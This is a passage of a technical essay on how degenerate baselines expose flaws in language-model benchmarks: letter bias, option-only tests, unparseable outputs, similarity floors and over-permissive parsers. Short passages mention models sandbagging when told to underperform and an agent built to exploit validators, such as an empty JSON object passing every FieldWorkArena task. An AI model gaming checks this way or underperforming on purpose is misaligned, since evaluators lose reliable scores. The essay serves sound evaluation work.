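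Rotation means asking every question K times, once with the correct option in each of the K positions. If a model's choices don't depend on the content, its accuracy when the correct option is in position j is q_j, the rate at which it chooses that position. These rates add up to one, so its average accuracy is 1/K, however strongly it favours some positions. Rotation takes K times as many model calls. A stricter rule gives credit for a question only when the model is right in every position. A model that always chooses the same position then scores zero, but a model that can answer the question also gets no credit if positional bias causes a single error.

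Balanced accuracy requires no change to the test. The evaluator calculates the success rate separately for each correct answer and averages the rates. Always answering A scores 100 per cent on the A questions and zero on the others, an average of 25 per cent. The partial solver averages (35 + 40 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 38.75 per cent. The drawback is that each question with a rare answer counts for more. One D question moves the score 2.7 times as far as one A question, and in Finley's data one tornado would count as much as 54 occasions without one. The score can be very noisy when an answer has few examples.

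Cohen's kappa subtracts what a model's own habits would earn:

kappa = (accuracy − Σ q_k × p_k) / (1 − Σ q_k × p_k).

Here q_k is the share of the model's answers that are k. If a model always gives the same answer, its accuracy equals Σ q_k × p_k, so its kappa is zero whichever letter it repeats. With two possible answers, kappa is the same as the Heidke score. Kappa is harder to explain than a percentage, and two models with equal accuracy can get different kappas because they favour different letters. It is also undefined when every answer in the key and every answer from the model is the same letter, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

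The simplest remedy is to publish how often each model chose each letter, alongside how often that letter is correct in the key. This doesn't change any scores, but it lets readers calculate Σ q_k × p_k themselves, and it would distinguish the two models that scored 38 per cent.

### A model that answered "A" to almost everything

In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B into a ternary model, which stores each weight as one of only three values. They tested the result, called Cloe, on MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. Cloe scored 22.97 per cent, which at first looked like a catastrophic loss of knowledge. When they counted its answers, they found that it had chosen "A" on 13,852 questions, or 98.6 per cent.

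This was hard to tell from the score alone, because a constant answer can look like unlucky guessing. Cloe's result implies that A is correct on roughly 23 per cent of MMLU questions, so some other letter must be correct on more than 25 per cent. A script that always gave that letter would have beaten Cloe.

Malik and colleagues replaced the letters with the text of the options. For each option, they calculated the probability the model assigned to that text as an answer, adjusted for length, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's choice. A preference for the letter A can't affect this score. With this method, Cloe got 27.3 per cent on MMLU, still below the 31.7 per cent threshold they list for the task.

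That bar seems to be how often the most common answer position was correct in the questions they used. If so, it is stricter than necessary, because a model judged on each option's text can't favour a position unless the prompt also lists the options in order. But Cloe doesn't clearly beat 25 per cent either. The rounding of the scores suggests about 300 questions per task, and with that many, two standard errors come to five points.

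The new scoring method had its own drawback. The original, uncompressed model appears to have scored 44.7 per cent by letter but only 27.0 per cent by text, so the text scores alone make the two models look equally lacking in knowledge. Better evidence that Cloe had lost knowledge comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from a model's internal activations. The probe was right on 43.8 per cent of questions for the original model and on less than 27 per cent for Cloe. The first score had therefore suggested the right conclusion about Cloe, but it wasn't evidence for that conclusion, because Cloe answered "A" regardless of the question.

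The letter counts also need careful interpretation. The original model chose D on 59 per cent of the questions and still scored well above any constant answer, so a model can strongly favour one letter and still know the material. After further training, Cloe chose A on only 48 per cent of the questions, but its score rose no higher than 24.3 per cent. Capable models can also settle on one letter when told to underperform, so the counts don't show why a model favours a letter.

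Constant answers caused the opposite error on three other tasks in the study. Cloe gave one label throughout each task, so its scores equalled the share of examples with the most common label. The scores still looked respectable, at 62.7 per cent on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 69.7 per cent on MRPC (paraphrases) and 65.7 per cent on CoLA (grammaticality). The original model's scores were identical, so the study's main measure, the share of the original's score that Cloe kept, showed no damage from compression.

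Malik and colleagues therefore count a task as evidence of ability only if it passes two tests:

accuracy > max(chance, majority share) + 2 standard errors

balanced accuracy > chance + 2 standard errors.

The first check rules out the three constant answers above, and so does the second, because a constant label scores 50 per cent balanced accuracy on a two-label task. Cloe passed both checks on ten tasks, where it kept an average of 77.1 per cent of the original model's score.

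### Fixed habits in self-reports and surveys

In questionnaire research, a response set is a habit of answering in a certain way regardless of an item's content. Clinical psychologists check for such habits before interpreting a personality profile, because the answers of a person who agrees with everything give no information about individual items. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) applied similar checks to language models' reports about their own answers. Twenty models answered 524 items. After each answer, the model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer, and whether it would bet on being right.

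Always making the same decision scores well here for the same reason that always forecasting "no tornado" scores well on Finley's data, which is that one outcome is much more common than the other. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and keeps every answer, 90 of its 100 decisions to keep are correct, but those decisions don't help identify the ten wrong answers.

One of Cacioli's indices measures fixed responding as the number of answers kept or the number withdrawn, whichever is larger, divided by the total. It equals 1 for a model that always makes the same choice. Other indices measure how often a model keeps wrong answers or withdraws correct ones. Cacioli tested the whole screening procedure on made-up respondents, and it flagged both the one that always kept its answers and the one that always withdrew them.

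However, the screen passed a respondent that kept 80 per cent of its answers at random. Cacioli considers this correct, since the screen is meant to detect extreme habits. But that respondent is also a degenerate baseline, with no information about which answers are right, so passing the screen can't establish that a model's reports are informative. Establishing that requires the further test Cacioli ran, which correlates each model's decisions to keep an answer with whether the answer was correct.

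Four of the 20 real models failed the screen, and Cacioli judged their self-reports uninterpretable. Qwen 80B Think kept 97.4 per cent of its wrong answers, and its decisions had a correlation of only 0.05 with correctness. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the correlation was almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 failed instead because it withdrew correct answers far more often than wrong ones. Its correlation was −0.80, so its decisions were strongly related to correctness, but in the wrong direction. The 16 models that passed had a modest average correlation of 0.18. Cacioli set some of the thresholds from these same 20 models and tested each model once, so the thresholds need checking on other models.

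For simulated surveys, the proportional guesser may be a more revealing baseline than the modal one. These evaluations often compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread among people. On the 100-question test, always answering A would fail this comparison, while a proportional guesser would match the target frequencies almost exactly. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* includes a proportional control that draws each answer at random from the human frequencies for that item. It closely matched the human answers to individual personality questions, but its correlations between personality traits were off by 0.170 on average. A second control that also approximated the relationships between items was off by 0.040. Matching the human frequencies on each question therefore doesn't show that a simulated population reproduces the relationships between people's answers.

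### Showing the options without the question

An option-only test hides the question and asks a model to choose from the options. Like the modal-letter model, the tested model may score well above 1/K, but it does so by reading the content of the options. A high score points to a flaw in the items rather than an uneven answer key, so balancing the key won't fix it. The tested model is not a degenerate baseline, since it may have plenty of the tested knowledge, so its score should not be used to set the floor.

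For example, one question in a Ukrainian examination for judges asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The options include "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the civil code's wording, so someone who knows the code could pick the right option without seeing the question.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran option-only tests on four open models and three benchmarks. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Of the three benchmarks, only HellaSwag had human-written correct answers and machine-written wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were correct.

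Balepur and colleagues then tested whether memorised answers were the cause. They kept the question but removed any useful difference between the options, for example by making all four identical. The models beat the majority baseline only once, and barely, so exact memorisation was probably not the main explanation. The models usually did worse when they judged options one at a time than when they saw all four together, at least on the science questions of ARC and on MMLU, so they seem to have compared the options. They could sometimes also work out the missing question. In 43 cases where LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question from the options and then chose correctly, 42 per cent of its questions matched the meaning of the original. A high option-only score can therefore reflect some real reasoning, though not the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

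More recent models can score above the floor on professional examinations without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 questions from the Ukrainian judges' examination. Always answering A scores 28.9 per cent, but choosing the option with the most words raises the floor to at least 30.1 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3 per cent with the question hidden.

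Ovcharov tried to repair the test by removing questions that Haiku could answer blind, from the options alone. Ovcharov gave Haiku each set of options in eight random orders and removed the question if Haiku answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku's blind score fell to 20.4 per cent. Ovcharov then ran other models blind on the filtered test and subtracted from each model's score Σ q_k × p_k, the score expected from its letter preferences alone.

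| Model | Answers that were A | Blind score | Expected from letter habits | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92 per cent of the questions, and A was correct on 29 per cent of them. Without the correction, it would seem to get more information from the answer options than DeepSeek R1. GPT-5.6 spread its answers almost evenly over the four letters and was right on half the questions, so the frequency of each letter in the answer key can't explain its score.

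A rotation test on 400 of the filtered questions confirmed this. GPT-5.6 scored about 50 per cent on average over the four positions. Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred the last option, and its blind accuracy ranged from 12.2 per cent when the correct option came first to 65.0 per cent when it came last. Its four accuracies added up to 1.43. They would have added up to 1 if it had chosen by position alone, so it was also using the content. It chose the first option about as rarely when the labels were changed from Latin letters to Cyrillic ones or digits, which suggests that new labels do little to correct this kind of position bias.

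Models might score highly blind because they have memorised the examination, whose questions and answer key have been online since 2024. Ovcharov tested whether models could reproduce a hidden wrong option word for word. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes could, but their blind scores were no higher on those questions than on the rest. This makes memorisation less likely as an explanation, though still possible.

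Rewriting the wrong options didn't work either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet 4.6's blind score fell from 38.6 to 16.8 per cent. A score that far below chance (25 per cent) is also a flaw, because a model could score higher by avoiding the options that look right. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models, which might work better than filtering with one but would remove more questions.

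LEXam, a set of Swiss university law examinations, showed no such problem in the same blind test. In its 1,655 four-option questions, the options only refer to numbered statements in the question, for example "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 per cent with the question hidden, and 80.8 and 64.2 per cent respectively with it shown. The options mean nothing without the question, which plausibly explains why LEXam differs from the other set of examinations, though the comparison covers only these two sets.

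## Answers that cannot be read

A silent model is a degenerate baseline that returns an empty reply to every question, so its score depends entirely on how the evaluation treats unparseable outputs. Every evaluation has a rule for these, even if nobody chose it deliberately, because the code has to do something with them. FLARE assigns them a default label, which rewards a silent model. These rules also affect real models. When most of a model's outputs are unparseable, the choice of rule can change its score by more than 80 percentage points.

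### Why a parser finds no answer

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks (48,662 questions) by running ten models on them. They found several kinds of unparseable output, which have different causes and need different remedies.

Some outputs are empty. The settings released with RedSage-Bench, one of the eight, end each reply at its first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the first line break came during the reasoning. The parser therefore received nothing, and the model scored zero. It scored 85.9 per cent when Berriche and colleagues let it finish.

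Other outputs stop too early. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, Huang and Liu (2026) examined 201 attempts at mathematics problems in which a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave no parseable final answer. In 198 of them, the model had reached its 1,024-token limit. The other three stated a conclusion in notation the parser didn't support, so a better parser was the obvious remedy only for them.

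An output can also be clear to a person but in the wrong format. On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter and then added more text. It scored 0.3 per cent when the scorer required an exact match and 80.0 per cent when the reply only had to begin with the right letter.

Sometimes a person couldn't extract an answer either. When asked to classify a software flaw, Llama-3.3 described the correct category, then proposed and rejected others in a loop without settling on one. On the same task, some of Gemma-4's outputs were gibberish, such as the number 262594 repeated over and over. A refusal is easy to understand but still contains no answer. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models know which social norms apply everywhere and which belong to one culture. The paper's range of harmful-response rates excludes one model, which systematically refused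 part of the test.

Finally, some failures come from the evaluation setup rather than the model. SecEval, another of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, limits replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation code stored the error messages as answers. The parser found stray option letters in some of them, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 per cent without answering any questions. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4 per cent.

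### Four policies

Let c be coverage, a the accuracy among readable outputs, and K the number of options. The last column of the table gives the values when 10 of 100 outputs are readable, 9 of those 10 are correct, and each question has four options.

| Policy | Score | c = 0.10, a = 0.90, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count unparseable outputs as wrong | c × a | 9% |
| Exclude them | a | 90% |
| Give them chance credit | c × a + (1 − c) / K | 31.5% |
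| Re-read them or ask again | Recalculate with a higher c | Depends on the answers recovered |

The first three scores describe the same 100 outputs, so a reader who sees only "90%" could reach the opposite conclusion about the model from one who sees only "9%".

Re-reading the outputs is rarely enough on its own. Suppose a more flexible parser finds an answer in 60 of the 90 unreadable outputs, and 45 of those answers are right. Coverage rises to 0.70 and the total number of correct answers to 54, so accuracy among the readable outputs falls to 77 per cent. The evaluator still needs a rule for the other 30 outputs. The score is 54 per cent if they count as wrong, 61.5 per cent if they receive chance credit and 77 per cent if they are excluded. The choice of rule now matters much less, because the gap between the lowest and highest scores has shrunk from 81 points to 23.

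Some programs give chance credit by choosing a random option for each unreadable output. On average, this gives the same score as adding 1/K for each one, but it adds noise. With 90 random choices among four options, the standard deviation is about four correct answers, so the model's score could change by several points if the same outputs were scored twice.

The policies are easier to compare if they are written as one formula:

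score = c × a + (1 − c) × r.

Here r is the success rate the evaluator assumes for the unreadable outputs. Counting them as wrong sets r to zero, and giving them chance credit sets it to 1/K. Excluding them sets r equal to a, so even dropping these outputs gives the same score as assuming that the model would have been right on them as often as on the others.

When a score measures the size of an error, the scorer must decide how large an error to assign to an unreadable answer. AthenaBench asks models to rate the severity of a vulnerability, which yields a score from 0 to 10, and its released code drops ratings it can't parse. Berriche and colleagues instead gave each of these an error of 10. This lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points, and took Gemma-4 from 85.4 to zero. The penalty is harsh, since a script that always guessed 5 would never be off by more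 than 5.

### The range that missing answers leave open

An evaluator can avoid assuming any value of r by reporting the whole range. If the parser had recovered an answer from every output, the model's accuracy would lie between

c × a and c × a + (1 − c).

The lower end of the range assumes that all the missing answers were wrong, and the upper end assumes that all were right. In the example, the range is 9 to 99 per cent, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about the model from the test.

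This worst-case interval has a width of 1 − c, so ten times as many questions won't narrow it if the model still answers only a tenth of them readably. A confidence interval does shrink as the test gets longer, because it reflects the luck of which questions were on the test.

Even when coverage is high and the interval is narrow, unparsable replies can affect which model ranks higher. In *EgoDyn-Bench*, Schäfer, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models how a car was moving in three-second videos, and reported the share of parsable replies alongside each model's accuracy. All of GPT-5.1's replies were parsable, and its accuracy was 54.3 per cent. For a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, 94.3 per cent of replies were parsable and accuracy was 53.6 per cent. The missing replies can move Gemini's accuracy by at most 5.7 points, but that is enough to put either model ahead.

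The true value of r varies between models, as a study of early-literacy knowledge in English and Kiswahili shows. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) used six text patterns to search each multiple-choice reply for an answer, and a judge model re-read the reply if none matched. Their counts for the 137 English questions allow a comparison between the policies and the results of the re-reading.

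| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored before re-reading | 103 | 97 |
| Score if the rest count as wrong | 69.3% | 38.0% |
| Score with chance credit | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Score if the rest are excluded | 92.2% | 53.6% |
| Score after re-reading | 94.2% | 48.9% |

All 34 answers recovered from Claude were right, compared with 15 of the 40 recovered from Qwen. Excluding the unreadable outputs therefore slightly underrates Claude and overrates Qwen. Counting them as wrong underrates Claude by 25 points and Qwen by 11, which makes the gap between the two models look smaller than it is.

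In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues also list 19 combinations of model and task in which excluding unreadable outputs and counting them as wrong gave scores more than five points apart. They then ran every model through a standardised pipeline, which used a judge model to read the replies and a clearer output instruction where the original caused trouble. In all 19 cases, the score with exclusions was closer to the standardised score. Five of these cases show how much the remaining error varied.

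| Model and task | Counted as wrong | Excluded | Standardised pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron, attack techniques (SECURE) | 8.6% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.3, multiple choice (CTI-Bench) | 24.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| Foundation-Sec, multiple choice (CTI-Bench) | 27.8% | 32.9% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-4, software weaknesses (SECURE) | 0.6% | 42.9% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-4, root causes (CTI-Bench) | 0.2% | 100.0% | 70.9% |

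Exclusion worked very well in the first two rows and badly in the last two, where it relied on about 14 and two readable answers respectively. In the middle row, Foundation-Sec's coverage was about 84 per cent, so its worst-case interval ran from 27.8 to about 43 per cent, yet the model later scored 56.4. The interval allows only for missing answers, not for those that the parser misread or that the model would have changed given a better prompt.

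### A prompt that silenced a model

CyberMetric is a set of 500 multiple-choice questions. Its prompt ends with an instruction to always reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Four of the ten models didn't treat the X as a placeholder. Foundation-Sec, a model specialised in cybersecurity, returned empty replies on 490 questions, and Primus-Nemotron did the same on 401. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404, and Primus-Merged continued the instructions on 343.

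The released code counted these outputs as wrong. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0 per cent, compared with a median of 91.9 per cent for the models that the prompt hadn't affected. Foundation-Sec's worst-case interval ran from 1 per cent to at least 99 per cent, so its score was consistent with almost any level of knowledge. Berriche and colleagues found no answer in any of the rejected outputs, so no parser could have extracted one. In the standardised pipeline, which replaced the placeholder with a clearer instruction, Foundation-Sec scored 85.2 per cent.

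The placeholder may not account for the whole difference. The standardised pipeline also required locally run models to write at least 50 tokens, to prevent empty replies, and used a judge model to read the answers. Berriche and colleagues therefore present the 90.9-point gap as a comparison with other models, not as a measured effect of one change. Still, a model without much cybersecurity knowledge seems unlikely to have scored 85.2 per cent on four-option questions.

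When Berriche and colleagues standardised the pipelines of the eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in at least one ranking. Gemma-4, which had produced many unreadable outputs, rose in all eight. These shifts also reflect changes to prompts, length limits and scoring rules, and the standardised rankings depend on choices that other evaluators could reasonably make differently. The original rankings depended at least as much on such choices, which were seldom documented. Only one benchmark documented how to handle unreadable answers, and its official method never produces any because it compares the probabilities of the option letters.

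### Should silence score zero?

The main argument for counting unparseable outputs as wrong is that a silent model then scores zero, as a system with no ability should. If unparseable outputs receive chance credit instead, the silent model scores 25 per cent on four-option questions. If they are excluded, it has no score, because the calculation divides zero by zero, and a single lucky answer would give it 100 per cent. On CTI-Bench's root-cause task, for example, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, and the released scoring rule reported 100.0 per cent.

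Counting unanswered questions as wrong also stops a model from raising its score by answering only easy ones. Suppose a model would get 95 per cent of 30 easy questions right and 40 per cent of 70 hard ones. If it answers everything, its expected score is 56.5 per cent. If it leaves the hard questions unanswered, excluding them raises its score to 95 per cent, while counting them as wrong lowers it to 28.5 per cent. This can happen without any attempt to game the test, for example if the model runs out of tokens more often on hard problems or has learned to decline when it is unsure.

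The objection to this rule is that it mixes format-following with the ability the test is meant to measure. Berriche and colleagues checked the eight benchmarks and found that none was meant to test format-following. A security team that chose between models on the CyberMetric scores would have rejected Foundation-Sec because of how it responded to one placeholder. The objection does not apply when a test measures output that another program has to read. An answer in the wrong format is useless to that program and should count as a failure.

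For a test of knowledge, both sides have a point, and an evaluator can satisfy them by reporting coverage along with both scores. If coverage is 10 per cent, and the model got 9 per cent of all questions and 90 per cent of readable answers correct, a reader can infer that the model either has an ability the pipeline failed to capture or happened to answer the easy questions. Neither score should then go into a ranking until someone has looked at the outputs. Reporting all three figures takes almost no extra work, since any two determine the third, provided the model got at least one question right.

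Failures on the evaluator's side need separate treatment. In their own pipeline, Berriche and colleagues count a model's empty reply as wrong, but if the judge model fails to return a verdict, they drop the question from both the numerator and the denominator. No judge failures occurred in their runs. The rejected GPT-5.4 requests were also failures on the evaluator's side, but excluding them would have left no questions, so the only sensible response was to fix the limit and rerun the test.

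### What evaluators do now

Papers published in 2026 follow different rules, and two well-known older benchmarks introduced yet another.

| Source | Treatment of an unparseable answer |
|---|---|
| Huang and Liu | Counts as wrong |
| CTI-Bench's root-cause task, as Berriche and colleagues found it | Excluded |
| MMMU and MMLU-Pro, as first published | Replaced by a random option |
| Lelièvre and colleagues | Re-read by a judge model, then excluded if still unclear |
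| Liang and colleagues | Stays in the denominator but doesn't count as an error |

MMMU (2023) is a set of college-level questions with images, and MMLU-Pro (2024) is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The paper introducing each benchmark describes choosing a random option when the parser finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question. Under this rule, a model that gave no valid answers would average 10 per cent on questions with ten options. Either project may have changed its code since, and other evaluation libraries score the same questions with their own code, so a current score on either benchmark is not enough to tell which rule was used.

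The rule that Liang and colleagues use has a different effect, because their main results are error rates. If an unreadable output adds to the denominator but never to the errors, it lowers the error rate exactly as a correct answer would. In the combined formula, this sets r to 1. A silent model would have an error rate of zero when classifying norms, the best possible result. The same problem affects any test where lower scores are better. The rule's effect on the published rates depends on how many of each model's outputs were unreadable.

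Lelièvre and colleagues rarely needed the judge, because text patterns were enough to extract every multiple-choice answer for about 90 per cent of models in each language. They also record whether a pattern, the judge or neither produced the verdict for each item, and report how many items stayed unscored. Readers can use these records to recalculate the scores under a stricter rule.

### Raising coverage without bending the test

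The best remedy is usually to reduce the number of unreadable outputs, but the evaluator should develop the fixes using outputs set aside for that purpose. Someone who adjusts a parser while watching the test scores can easily keep changes that help a favoured model and overlook those that would help its rivals. The parser may also become too closely fitted to the test outputs and fail on the next model.

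Huang and Liu fixed their answer instruction before running the main comparisons. They used 65 problems that didn't appear in the main experiment to find an instruction that would produce a final answer within 32 tokens. Their first instruction allowed the model to continue its derivation, and none of 390 calls gave a valid answer. They then asked for a single line with the final answer and no explanation. All 390 new outputs had the right format, and the parser could read 389 of them.

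That experiment also shows how asking again differs from re-reading, which can only find an answer the model has already given. A new request gives the model another chance to solve the problem. For the 198 attempts that had run out of tokens, Huang and Liu sent a new request for the final answer. The model was right 9.09 per cent of the time when the request contained only the question, and 33.84 per cent when it also included the unfinished draft. Much of the work in the failed attempts was evidently usable, though marking them wrong would have given it no credit. But a model that gets a second request has had more computation than one that answered the first time. An evaluator who allows retries should fix the number in advance, offer them to every model and report the first-attempt scores as well.

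A retry also won't help much if the prompt is the problem. On CyberMetric, Berriche and colleagues compared choosing the most probable next token at each step with sampling tokens at random. Random sampling raised Primus-Merged's score from 17.2 to 57.2 per cent, largely because the model used the required format more often. Foundation-Sec's score rose only from 1.0 to 2.8 per cent.

Scoring the probabilities of the option letters avoids the problem, because coverage is then always 100 per cent. But on RedSage-Bench, this method raised Gemma-4's score by 40.9 points over its written answers and lowered Qwen3.6's by 26.7, so it measures something different from the answers a user would see. The services that ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the audit also didn't provide the probabilities it needs.

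Re-reading with a judge model needs its own check, because the judge may supply an answer that the model never gave. Berriche and colleagues instructed their judge to extract what the model had said without correcting or improving it. The judge reported no answer in 1,733 cases, and a second judge agreed in 94.6 per cent of them. Two people then checked 120 hard cases, half from these no-answer cases and half from cases where the judge and a text pattern gave different results, and found the judge right in 113. It made errors in both directions, including giving credit for answers the model had never committed to.

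## Scoring rules that accept too much

A scorer over-credits when it gives credit to outputs that don't show the tested ability. Some scorers are judge models, but many over-credit because of a fixed rule written in a few lines of code. These rules range from giving a little credit to almost any text of the right length to giving full marks to a single character.

### Similarity scores that never reach zero

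When the correct answer is long, a model that gets most of it right arguably deserves some credit. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, asked seven models to decrypt 501 English texts encrypted in nine ways. The methods ranged from the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, to AES, a modern standard that nobody can break in practice without the key. They compared each reply with the original text using exact match, BLEU and normalised edit similarity, among other measures.

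Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The similarity score is

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.

One reply shows why a graded score is useful. The original was "Success is the sum of small efforts", and Gemini 1.5 Pro returned "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts". Exact match scores this reply zero, although six of its seven words are right. The reply is six single-character edits away from the 35-character original, so its similarity is 0.83.

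Maskey and colleagues also scored a degenerate baseline of "Lorem Ipsum" placeholder text, which had nothing to do with the messages. Its exact match was zero and its BLEU score was 0.0004 (on a scale of 0 to 1), but its edit similarity was 0.18 or 0.19 on every cipher, almost a fifth of the maximum.

Suppose the metals question asked for a word instead of a letter, and a model answered "copper" when the correct answer was "mercury". Turning "copper" into "mercury" takes five substitutions and one insertion. That makes six edits for a seven-letter word, so the similarity is 1 − 6/7 ≈ 0.14. The model gets this credit because the sixth letter of both words is "r".

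Two texts have a similarity of zero only if no alignment of their characters saves an edit, which almost never happens with long texts in the same alphabet. If character k has frequency p_k in both texts, the expected share of positions that match is Σ p_k², which is also the expected score of a proportional guesser. If one character in six is a space, spaces alone match at 1/36 of positions, or 2.8 per cent, and common letters add more. Edit distance then uses the alignment that needs the fewest edits, which can shift parts of a text to line up further matches.

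To reveal this floor, a baseline's output has to be roughly as long as the correct answer. An empty reply has zero similarity to any text, and a single full stop would score at most 0.01 against a 100-character text. An echo model's output is often about the right length, and it may also share the answer's layout. For example, one of the benchmark's Caesar messages is "wkh rqob olplw lv brxu lpdjlqdwlrq.", which decodes to "The only limit is your imagination." The five spaces and the full stop are in the same places, so returning the message unchanged scores at least 6/35, or 0.17.

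Averaged over all nine ciphers, with no worked examples in the prompt, Gemini had a similarity of 0.22 and Mistral 7B had 0.17. Without the filler's score of 0.18 for comparison, both results could be mistaken for weak but real ability. The filler's score is not a strict minimum, since Mistral scored 0.05 on Morse code, perhaps because its replies were much longer or shorter than the originals. Maskey and colleagues rely on exact match and BLEU for strict correctness, and interpret edit similarity only when it is above the filler's level.

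An evaluator can also rescale the score as (score − floor) / (1 − floor). With a floor of 0.18, Gemini's 0.22 becomes 0.05, while GPT-4o's 0.88 on the Caesar cipher becomes 0.85. Rescaling mostly affects low scores, which readers are most likely to misinterpret.

Other similarity measures may have much higher floors. The same study reports BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings, the numerical representations a language model assigns to words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted 42 per cent of the short texts exactly and had a BERTScore of 0.89, while Mistral 7B decrypted none and still had 0.81. The study gives no filler score for this measure, but if the floor is near 0.81, most of the scale from 0 to 1 is useless here.

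Averaging several measures makes a floor harder to recognise. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) averages exact match, BLEU and edit similarity. Filler text that scored 0, 0 and 0.18 on these measures would average 0.06. All five models scored between 0.04 and 0.07 on four of the nine ciphers, including AES. Without the filler result for comparison, readers could mistake a score of 0.06 for slight ability.

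A benchmark can give partial credit and still give a degenerate baseline a score of zero. ProgramBench gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, asks it to write a replacement, and scores the share of tests that the replacement passes. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the builders keep a test only if the original program passes it and a dummy program fails it. The dummy therefore scores zero, but another trivial program, such as one that always prints a help message, might pass a few tests.

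### Any mention of the right answer

A more generous rule gives full marks if the correct answer appears anywhere in the output. It accepts correct replies that a strict comparison with the single word "mercury" would reject, such as "The only one that is liquid at room temperature is mercury". But it also accepts "iron, copper, mercury or lead" and "any of them except mercury".

This rule searches the output for the correct answer, so an output that names every option is marked correct on every question. FLARE's parser, by contrast, picks a label without using the answer key. The rule also favours models that write long replies, since each extra sentence is another chance to mention the answer.

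Scoring by plain text search is especially prone to accepting wrong numerical answers. If the answer is 7, the search also finds it in "17" and "1947". A script that prints the whole numbers from 1 to 100 would get full marks on any test whose answers are all whole numbers in that range. An echo model, which repeats the question, might not reveal this fault because an arithmetic question doesn't usually contain its own answer. A test with numerical answers therefore needs the number-printing script as a baseline.

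An evaluator can tighten the rule by giving credit only when the output names the correct option and no other. The echo model then scores zero, but so does a model that writes "mercury, because lead melts at 327 degrees". The evaluator can instead ask for the final answer on a separate line and search only that line. This keeps the explanation out of the search, but produces more unparseable outputs when models ignore the instruction.

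### Stray letters read as answers

Some parsers look for the required format first and, if they don't find it, take the first option letter that stands alone in the text. This fallback can extract the answer from replies such as "I would go for C", but it can also find an answer where the model gave none, as happened with the loan codes in German credit and the error messages in SecEval. The any-mention rule at least requires the correct answer to appear in the output, whereas this fallback can give a model credit for a letter that has nothing to do with the options.

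A parser that accepts any standalone capital letter as an answer can mistake ordinary prose for a choice. "A metal with a low melting point" begins with such a letter, and a reply about nutrition may mention vitamin C. On a test with ten options, labelled A to J, the parser would read "I think it is mercury" as a choice of the ninth option.

On the invented 100-question test, a script that replied "A dog barked in the street" to every question would score 40 per cent, the same as the modal-letter model, because the scoring rule would take the word "A" as an option letter. "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet" would score zero because it contains no standalone option letter. Filler in the language of the real replies is therefore a better check than Latin filler.

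Deleting the fallback may be too drastic, since it also recovers genuine answers. The evaluator can instead record which answers came from the fallback and report the score with and without them. If the two scores differ a lot, someone should read a sample of the outputs.

### Full marks for any output

In the extreme case, the scorer accepts any output that isn't empty. This can happen when a script checks that a reply exists, or that a file has the right format, without comparing the contents with the answer key.

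*FieldWorkArena* (2025) presents a benchmark from Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University that tests whether agents can support work in factories, warehouses and shops. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that the benchmark's validator, the program that decides whether an agent has succeeded, accepted an empty JSON object (`{}`) on every task. This finding rests on the team's own account, as *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes the wider audit, which Hao Wang led, but doesn't mention FieldWorkArena.

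Wang's team built its agent to exploit benchmarks, so it was an adversary, not a degenerate baseline. But sending an empty object takes no ingenuity, so a baseline that returned the emptiest reply the format allows would have exposed the same fault. An empty string or a full stop would be a less reliable test, because neither is valid JSON and a simple format check would reject both.

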